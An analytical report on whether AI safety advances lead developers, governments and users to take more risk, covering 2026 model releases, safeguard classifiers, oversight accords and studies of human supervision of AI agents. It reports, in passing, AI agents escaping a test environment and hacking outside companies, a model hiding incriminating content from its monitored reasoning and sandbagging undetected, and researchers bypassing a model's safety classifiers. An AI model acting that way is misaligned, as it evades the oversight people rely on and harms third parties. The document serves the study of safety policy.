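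Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and led early work on it at OpenAI, defended that work in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought it had sped up AI progress only a little, because companies could have got much of the same improvement by training models to imitate good answers, and someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He argued that without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when they realised their mistake. He also saw RLHF as a necessary first step towards supervising more capable systems. Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had much to do with the success of ChatGPT, which had drawn a great deal of money into the AI race.

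The two sides mostly argued about RLHF's effect on capability. Whether ChatGPT's release was a case of risk compensation depends on whether OpenAI would have kept a less well-behaved chatbot from the public. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot three months later despite its bad behaviour, so at least one company didn't treat good behaviour as essential. OpenAI may have been more cautious, but nothing about ChatGPT's release shows that it was.

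### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 the company applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not established whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards. The policy required them unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below the danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

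The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them under this limit would take a long time, making a thief easier to catch.

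Formally, Anthropic could release Opus 4 that May only because these safeguards were ready, but they never visibly delayed the release. The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explains that the company had started on them early, when its latest model did not need them. Without them, Anthropic might have delayed the model or run more tests to rule out the danger. Williams and Freund also found a footnote in the policy that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

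The planned release also helped to produce the safeguard. Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) credited it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, because it needed them to launch new models. An outside discovery that made classifiers cheaper could still have brought the release forward, but it might also have helped by making Anthropic more willing to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, that admission committed the company to expensive measures or even a pause, which gave it a reason not to admit it.

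The Opus 4 case therefore doesn't settle the question either, but it shows how a company can come to need a safeguard before it can sell a model.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is much better evidence, because the company said it was waiting for better safeguards. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model, according to the statement Willison quotes.

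Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that more organisations would get access to Mythos. It said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. 9to5Mac (2026) reported the expansion on 2 June, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

The safeguards were probably almost finished by then. In late May, Anthropic had said it was making swift progress and expected to offer models of this class to all customers soon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch. Even so, outsiders had a week at most between hearing that the safeguards didn't exist and having to rely on them.

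Competition could explain the hurry. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities, so Anthropic was giving up sales while preventing less harm than before. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* notes that the company was also preparing for a possible stock market listing.

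But neither explanation accounts for the form of the release. On 9 June Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners, while Fable 5, with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used, went to everyone. A company that cared only about sales or its share price would have had little reason to keep the less restricted version from most customers, or to make Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic did this so that fewer dangerous requests would get through, and knew it would frustrate users.

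This case supports the hypothesis that better safeguards lead to bolder releases, but the extra risk from hacking may have been small. Anthropic maintained that Fable 5 gave attackers no abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. If so, the safeguards kept nearly all of their benefit.

### The export controls on Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

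Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

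The government seems to have relaxed a rule because a safeguard had improved, but the improvement may have been small. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, blocking the technique in Fable 5 barely hindered attackers, who could use another model. The new classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work. The government may have been responding mainly to a visible fix for a visible problem. Redwood Research expects developers to use such fixes to satisfy poorly informed outsiders.

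Anthropic had an interest in describing the flaw as minor, although the company says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The government may have needed two weeks to study the evidence, and might have lifted the controls without the new classifier. When it did lift them, it only restored what it had allowed on 11 June, with the new classifier added. The episode is some evidence that safeguards affect what governments permit, but the government did not accept more risk than before.

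### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach this level. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

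Less than four weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that the model's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to others working on defence. The company also began monitoring the model whenever it used tools for customers, with classifiers that could stop a suspicious action.

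Some of the measured improvements are large. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. If people made as many attempts as before, each success would have to do almost five times as much damage to cancel the gain. That is possible, since Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. During one evaluation, it found and used two previously unknown flaws in a browser component. OpenAI's tests measured refusals rather than damage, so they can't show whether total risk went up or down.

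The safeguards also depended partly on reading the model's written reasoning, which became less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to perform badly on purpose without being caught, it succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. The company judged the combination of better behavior and weaker monitoring good enough, and released the model.

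OpenAI also held back training until its protections improved. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After the incident, it paused some training for two weeks and some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

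Astra supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than Fable 5. OpenAI delayed the model, explained why, and released it once it judged that the reason no longer applied. Unlike Anthropic, it did not release two forms of the same model to two audiences on the same day, although it did restrict the most dangerous abilities. It also judged its own safeguards while Anthropic had a powerful model on sale. OpenAI had not always been so careful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

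| Restriction | Began | Ended | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic keeps models of the Mythos class from the public | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| US export controls on Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 days |
| OpenAI prepares Astra for release after the first Critical warning | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 27 days |

These periods include work on the safeguards, so the time between finishing a safeguard and using it to justify a release was even shorter. The shorter that time is, the less good a safety advance can do before developers react. If an advance halved the monthly hazard of 1 percent in the earlier example, and the developer's response raised it back to 1 percent after two months, the offset over the first year would be about 84 percent.

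### Precautions that developers dropped anyway

Developers have relaxed some precautions without an improvement in safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Some staff and outside testers had only days to examine a new model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed the pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

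If OpenAI's explanation was complete, better evaluations led to shorter testing, and the shorter tests may have worked just as well. The testers, however, complained that the tests had become less thorough just as the models became more dangerous. Competition seems a more likely cause of the shorter testing than better evaluations, though both could have contributed.

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is a clearer case. The company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The policy's third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. One executive justified the change by saying that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

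Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report that found the highest standard of security against theft by foreign governments was not currently possible.

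None of these reasons is that AI had become safer. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had found practical, and weakened its promises about stronger safeguards that it didn't know how to build. Risk compensation predicts the opposite, that a company will relax where its protection has improved, so it doesn't explain this change. The case also shows that competition can lead a company to drop a commitment even when advances in safety research play no part.

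It is less certain how much restraint Anthropic gave up. The escape clause had always made the old promise conditional, and Williams and Freund had thought the company was unlikely ever to pause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have been embarrassing. The new policy also requires regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably because of these reports, but worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises and not the reports.

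In April, six weeks after dropping the commitment, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Its policy had never listed hacking as a formal risk category, and the new version no longer mentioned it. A company can therefore show more restraint than its written policy requires.

### Government testing in the United States

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded an order by President Biden that asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on those with possible military uses. In December 2025 he signed another order to protect AI companies from differing state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists as an achievement. The administration had loosened or opposed several rules before its own testing programme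 grew.

The US government shifted its AI policy toward safety after Mythos. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, which the government had since renegotiated to fit its own AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

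On 2 June the president ordered officials to write a framework for examining the most capable models. Participating companies give the government a model up to 30 days before its public release. The order states that this is not a licensing requirement. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the framework would stay secret, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests are or what happens to a model that does badly.

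This testing added to the rules in force in April 2026, and the government had few rules left for it to replace. The government acted because a model had turned out to be more dangerous than expected, which shows that its caution depends on how dangerous AI seems. It might therefore loosen its rules if AI came to seem safer, though these agreements are not an example of that.

Voluntary testing looks less favourable when compared with what the government might have done instead. While planning the order, the White House considered a formal government review of new models. Some officials preferred giving the government early access without the power to block a release, and the final order was closer to that. People at leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps." Voluntary testing may therefore have taken the place of stricter rules, though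 nobody can say whether the government would have adopted them.

The export controls that came ten days after the order showed that the government could take a model off the market even though its testing framework was voluntary. A company that knows this has a reason to take the tests seriously, but it also has a reason to fix whatever officials happen to notice, which might not be the most dangerous problem.

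In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed requiring outside experts to test the most powerful models and allowing the government to block any with unacceptable risks. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. OpenAI's record was more mixed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accused the company of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits.

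The testing agreements don't show whether safety advances lead to more risk-taking. A better test would be what officials and companies do after several models in a row pass. If officials then shorten the review or drop plans for a law, while companies release more dangerous models, the evaluations would have helped cause those changes.

### The petition and the White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a petition urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for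 pacing with White House officials.

The petition is some evidence against a simple version of risk compensation, in which better safeguards reassure the people who build AI. By then the companies had better classifiers, more monitoring and more outside testing than ever, yet many of their employees wanted to slow down. But capabilities had also improved and the evidence of danger had grown, including the Hugging Face incident, so the new models may have alarmed people more than the safeguards reassured them. In early September, a few days after OpenAI released Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

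But the signatories didn't control the decision. They wanted to slow down if everyone did, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is high. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because he thought China would not join one. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's own refusal in early October.

The government and the companies agreed on audits instead of limits on speed. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it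 again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It followed a series of safety failures, so it wasn't a response to safer AI. It risks replacing stronger measures by making them seem unnecessary. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, and said when he signed the Accord that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same event, and that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

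Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Amodei called it only "a start." Its text allows the four layers to be made law later. Senators were also drafting a bill that autumn to let the government block unsafe models, so the Accord had not obviously ended stricter proposals, and it is still unclear whether it will weaken them.

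The Accord does not slow the race in Gan's model because it sets no limit on speed, but its audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. If every lab doubled the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. Gan's equations imply that it would fall to about 65 percent if the labs did not speed up in response, so the speedup cancels about 25 percent of the reduction.

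The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. A company could therefore reassure customers and politicians by saying it had been audited, while keeping a bad result secret. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this unless the law also required companies to publish the findings.

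## How human supervision changes as AI systems seem more reliable

Researchers can measure changes in how carefully people check an AI system's work more easily than changes in companies' release decisions. A company decides only a few times a year whether to release a major model, usually for several reasons at once. Users decide many times a day how carefully to check the model's work, and they can check a little less each time. They also leave records, such as how often they approve an action or where they look while driving.

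Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less because it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes an error in 10 percent of its answers and its user catches 90 percent of those errors, so she misses errors in 1 percent of answers. A new version makes errors in only 2 percent of answers. If she checked as carefully as before, she would miss errors in 0.2 percent of answers. But she now sees so few errors that she starts to skim, and catches only 40 percent of them. She misses errors in 1.2 percent of answers, more than with the worse system, so her less careful checking offsets 125 percent of the expected improvement.

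If she caught half of the errors, the new version would be exactly as safe as the old one. If its error rate were below 1 percent, it would be safer than the old one even if she checked nothing. Complacency can therefore make a more reliable system less safe overall only when the system is reliable enough for people to relax but still needs checking. The share of errors caught can also fall because the errors a better system still makes may be harder to spot.

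### Drivers using partial automation

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, but the driver still has to watch the road. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo with one such system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. Cameras recorded how much of their time on major highways the drivers spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups.

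| Group | Without automation, weeks 1–2 | Without automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second half of the month they were more distracted with it, which is consistent with growing complacency. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start. The evidence for the increases in groups A and B is limited, because those 20 people used Pilot Assist for only about 1.6 hours in total during the last two weeks. Only group B's increase was statistically significant.

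More distraction should cause more crashes, but the automation might prevent enough crashes to make up for it. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for a net effect in police reports from 17 American states. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs that had only a feature to prevent drifting out of the lane. Nissans with partial automation crashed less on major highways. But they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system, so something else about the cars or their owners may explain the difference.

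A full offset would produce this result, but so would a system with little safety benefit to begin with. Automatic emergency braking already cuts rear-end crashes by up to half, which leaves fewer for partial automation to prevent. Cicchino also knew only which cars had the system, not whether it was on when they crashed. Nobody can calculate the offset without knowing how many crashes the system would have prevented with an attentive driver.

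Features that act only in an emergency have a better record. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 in which features such as emergency braking and lane departure prevention reduced insurance claims. Like stability control, emergency braking does nothing during ordinary driving, so drivers cannot hand any of that work over to it.

Complacency also stops mattering when nobody has to supervise. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared highly automated cars with human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles without a human supervisor. They seem to have passed the point where the system is safer alone than the driver it replaced. Partially automated cars have not reached that point, because they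 still need a driver to notice what the system misses.

### People working with AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code, the company's product for writing software and running commands on a user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

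Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users supervise as much as new ones. A new user who is asked about every step can refuse, and so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions had little to do with safety, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

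Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the study's best evidence that people checked less because the system had become more reliable. But a successful task can still leave a security hole that nobody notices for months.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users read the requests, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

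To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for, and they had less to lose than an ordinary user because they weren't working on their own projects.

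People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. The players and commands differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, so the rarity of threats may not explain the whole gap between the results. Still, tests in which something goes wrong every few minutes may overstate how well people supervise agents when problems are rare.

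Anthropic ran its experiment to compare people with "auto mode", an automated check that blocks risky commands without asking the user. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their approval to the automated check would have helped very little. Anthropic was testing its own product, though auto mode's advantage over the testers is very large.

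Auto mode is itself a safety advance that encourages more use. Among business customers, people who used it completed about 25 percent more code changes than others, although keener users may have been the first to adopt it. If auto mode caused all of that increase and dangerous commands rose in proportion, every 100 dangerous commands would become 125. A person approving commands by hand would have let through 86 of the original 100. Auto mode would let through 11 of those 100, or 14 of the 125, so the extra use would cancel about 4 percent of the safety gain. Use would have to grow almost eightfold to cancel all of it. This estimate applies only to people who previously approved commands by hand, and it leaves out any harm from giving the agent more ambitious work.

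The independent evidence on habituation comes mostly from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between their first reviews and their latest. Approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

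Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would still inspect their code as closely. That argument is weak because good code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Their stronger evidence is that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. If the agents had simply improved, all reviewers should have become more approving at about the same time. But reviewers may also have learned from experience that the code was better than they first thought, and the study did not measure code quality.

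People may also check less because there is too much to check. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) estimates that reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who used agents described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or short of time. They may not trust the agents any more than before. Checking less for these reasons counts as risk compensation only if people gave the agents more work because the agents seemed safer.

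Skipped checks have already contributed to accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the user approved a request whose effect wasn't clear, such as running a script that contained hidden harmful code. The reports can't show how often approval prevents an accident, because people rarely report accidents that were prevented.

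Deference can be hard to detect even when people do check an AI system's work. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But 77 percent repeated its arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to measure how much people rely on an AI system.

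### Warnings and safety labels

Warnings can change what people do without making them more careful. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car reminded them to pay attention when it didn't detect their hands moving the wheel, and the alerts became more urgent if they didn't respond. From the first week to the fourth, reminders per mile rose by 26 percent, while the more urgent alerts fell by 64 percent because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road or doing something else. Counting only the urgent alerts would have made the drivers seem more attentive over time.

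What people are told about a system beforehand may also affect how closely they supervise it. In the Volvo study, the training for groups A and B stressed the limits of Pilot Assist, while group C's stressed its benefits, and group C was by far the most distracted in the first two weeks. Reassurance may have made group C careless, but its drivers also had newer software and drove more than twice as far on highways, which could explain the difference instead. If the training was the cause, the caution it taught groups A and B wore off within a month.

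Giving users more information about an AI agent doesn't always help either. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had given up reading it because there was too much. What users are asked to approve also seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of requests to run a command but 39 percent of the plans it shows them before starting work. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and users see far fewer of them, although people may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

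None of these studies isolates the effect of a safety label. An experiment could do so by giving all participants the same AI answers, some of them wrong, and telling half the participants that the system had passed a safety evaluation. If that half caught fewer errors, the label would be the cause. Giving some participants a system that made fewer errors would show whether people respond more to a system's actual reliability or to what they are told about it.

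### When checking less is reasonable

Checking an AI system's answers takes time, and it catches fewer errors as the system improves. Suppose a careful check of one answer costs $5 and catches 90 percent of errors, and each uncaught error costs the user $100. When 10 percent of answers contain an error, a check prevents an average of $9 in losses, more than it costs. When 2 percent do, it prevents only $1.80, so a sensible user stops checking. The share of answers with an uncaught error then doubles, from 1 to 2 percent. With continued checking it would have fallen to 0.2 percent, so the loss of checking offsets 225 percent of the expected safety gain. Yet the user's average cost per answer, including checks and errors, falls from $6 to $2.

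If each error also costs other people $400, the check saves $9 in total and is still worth doing at the lower error rate. But the user has no reason to do it, because she gets only $1.80 of that. Reminding her to pay attention wouldn't help, because she isn't complacent in the psychological sense. She would need to bear more of the loss or have a cheaper way to check.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several signs that oversight is weakening. People might spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or disagree with the agent less often over time. Both would also happen if the agent had improved and people had noticed. A better sign, also from the paper, is that review time doesn't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex, because people should take longer over difficult work even when their trust is justified.

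Telling justified trust from complacency requires knowing how many errors the system makes, including those that nobody caught. An organisation could have experts thoroughly re-check a random sample of the work that reviewers had approved or rejected. If the harm from missed errors had grown by more than the value of the time saved, reviewers were checking too little. Planting harmless test errors of constant difficulty would show whether reviewers had become less attentive or the real errors had become harder to find. The organisation could also observe how reviewers respond when the system gets worse, perhaps after a faulty update or on an unfamiliar kind of task. Reviewers whose trust is justified should start checking more once errors become common, while those who have stopped looking won't notice the change.

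Few organisations now keep the records needed to do this. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

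## Estimating the offset for a safety advance and acting on it

A funder or official usually has to decide about a safety advance before it has had any effect. British officials have the same problem with home insulation. When a house becomes cheaper to heat, the people in it may turn up the heating, which officials call comfort taking. London Economics' *Comfort Taking Evidence Review* (2024) covered 30 papers and found the estimates too varied, and the methods too limited, to estimate the size of the effect. The UK government's *Valuation of energy use step by step toolkit guidance* still includes comfort taking in its calculation of what an energy policy will achieve. That seems right, because leaving it out would mean assuming it is zero.

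### Making the estimate

Estimating the offset starts with the harm that the advance would prevent if nobody reacted to it. Developers' own forecasts of this may be too high, as forecasts of energy savings tend to be, according to London Economics. The shortfall from an exaggerated forecast later looks like an offset, as probably happened with American seat-belt laws. It is safer to use results from outside testers and to allow for companies that won't adopt the advance.

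The next step is to name the decision that the advance could change and the person or body that makes it. "The company will open its next model to the public this year instead of limiting it to partners" is specific enough for people to put a probability on it, while "AI companies will take more risk" is too vague. The decision may also belong to a regulator who could shorten a review, or to customers who could stop checking a model's work. An advance that could change several decisions needs a separate estimate for each.

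Restraint can be judged by what the decision-maker has already given up because of this particular danger. A review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road safety research centre, describes six factors that Rune Elvik thought would make drivers adapt to a safety measure, including whether they had already adapted to the danger. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will probably speed up once the road is wider. For an AI company, the equivalent of slowing down might be holding back a finished model or switching off a feature. If nobody can name an example, the estimate should start low. It may need to rise later, because OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies agree on shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

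Some restraint depends on what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones it would aim to follow only if confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. If a safety advance leads one rival to speed up, this conditional restraint could end everywhere, including at companies that never use the advance. The estimated offset should also be higher if people outside the company would bear most of the loss from a disaster.

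It also matters whether the decision-maker will notice the advance. Hedlund, who reviewed risk compensation for injury prevention specialists, proposed a checklist. As Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid summarises it, people won't compensate for a measure if they don't notice it, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no reason to change their behaviour, or if someone tightly controls what they do. The checklist needs care when applied to companies, because customers may never hear about better protection against theft of a model's weights, but the executives who decide on releases will.

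Elvik also expected people to react more to measures that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than to measures that make accidents less harmful, such as airbags. An AI company gets regular feedback from a filter that stops bad answers, as drivers do from their brakes, but not from an emergency plan it has never used. The difference in reaction is probably smaller for a company than for a driver, since a company can read a test report on either the filter or the plan.

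The last thing to estimate is how long the decision-maker will take to adjust. Three restrictions on AI models ended in 2026 after work on safeguards, and each had lasted between 18 days and nine weeks. But customers' habits and national laws may take years to change.

### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a company's AI systems have a 1.0 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. A new safeguard would cut that to 0.5 percent if the company changed nothing else. But the company is also holding back a more capable model, and there is a 40 percent chance that the safeguard will lead it to release that model. If it did, the company's total risk would be 1.5 percent a year, even with the safeguard.

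expected yearly risk = (0.6 × 0.5%) + (0.4 × 1.5%) = 0.9%

The safeguard therefore lowers the expected risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, an offset of 80 percent. If the probability of release were 0.5, the expected risk would be 1.0 percent, exactly what it was without the safeguard, and the offset would be full. At any higher probability the safeguard would backfire. (Science Serving Society writes the same relationship as actual change = (1 + f) × expected change, so an offset of 80 percent is an f of −0.8.)

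The 80 percent offset is a probability-weighted average of two possible outcomes. The offset is zero if the company withholds the model and 200 percent if it releases it. The average is a reasonable guide for someone who funds many such projects, but a single case can't confirm or refute it.

A delay lowers the offset for a while. If the company needs six months to prepare the release, its risk in the first year is 0.5 percent without the release and about 1.0 percent with it, because the lower and higher levels of risk each apply for half the year. The expected risk for that year is 0.7 percent, and the offset is 40 percent. The offset is 60 percent over two years and approaches 80 percent over longer periods. The six months could help a great deal if people use them to make the new model safer, but not much if they only wait.

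Since the inputs are guesses, the result should be a range. For a safeguard like this one,

offset = p × (risk after the release − risk with the safeguard alone) ÷ (old risk − risk with the safeguard alone)

where p is the probability that the safeguard causes the release. The table gives the offset for three values of p and three levels of risk after the release.

| Probability of release (p) | Risk after release 0.8% | Risk after release 1.5% | Risk after release 3.0% |
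| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 80% | 200% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 140% | 350% |

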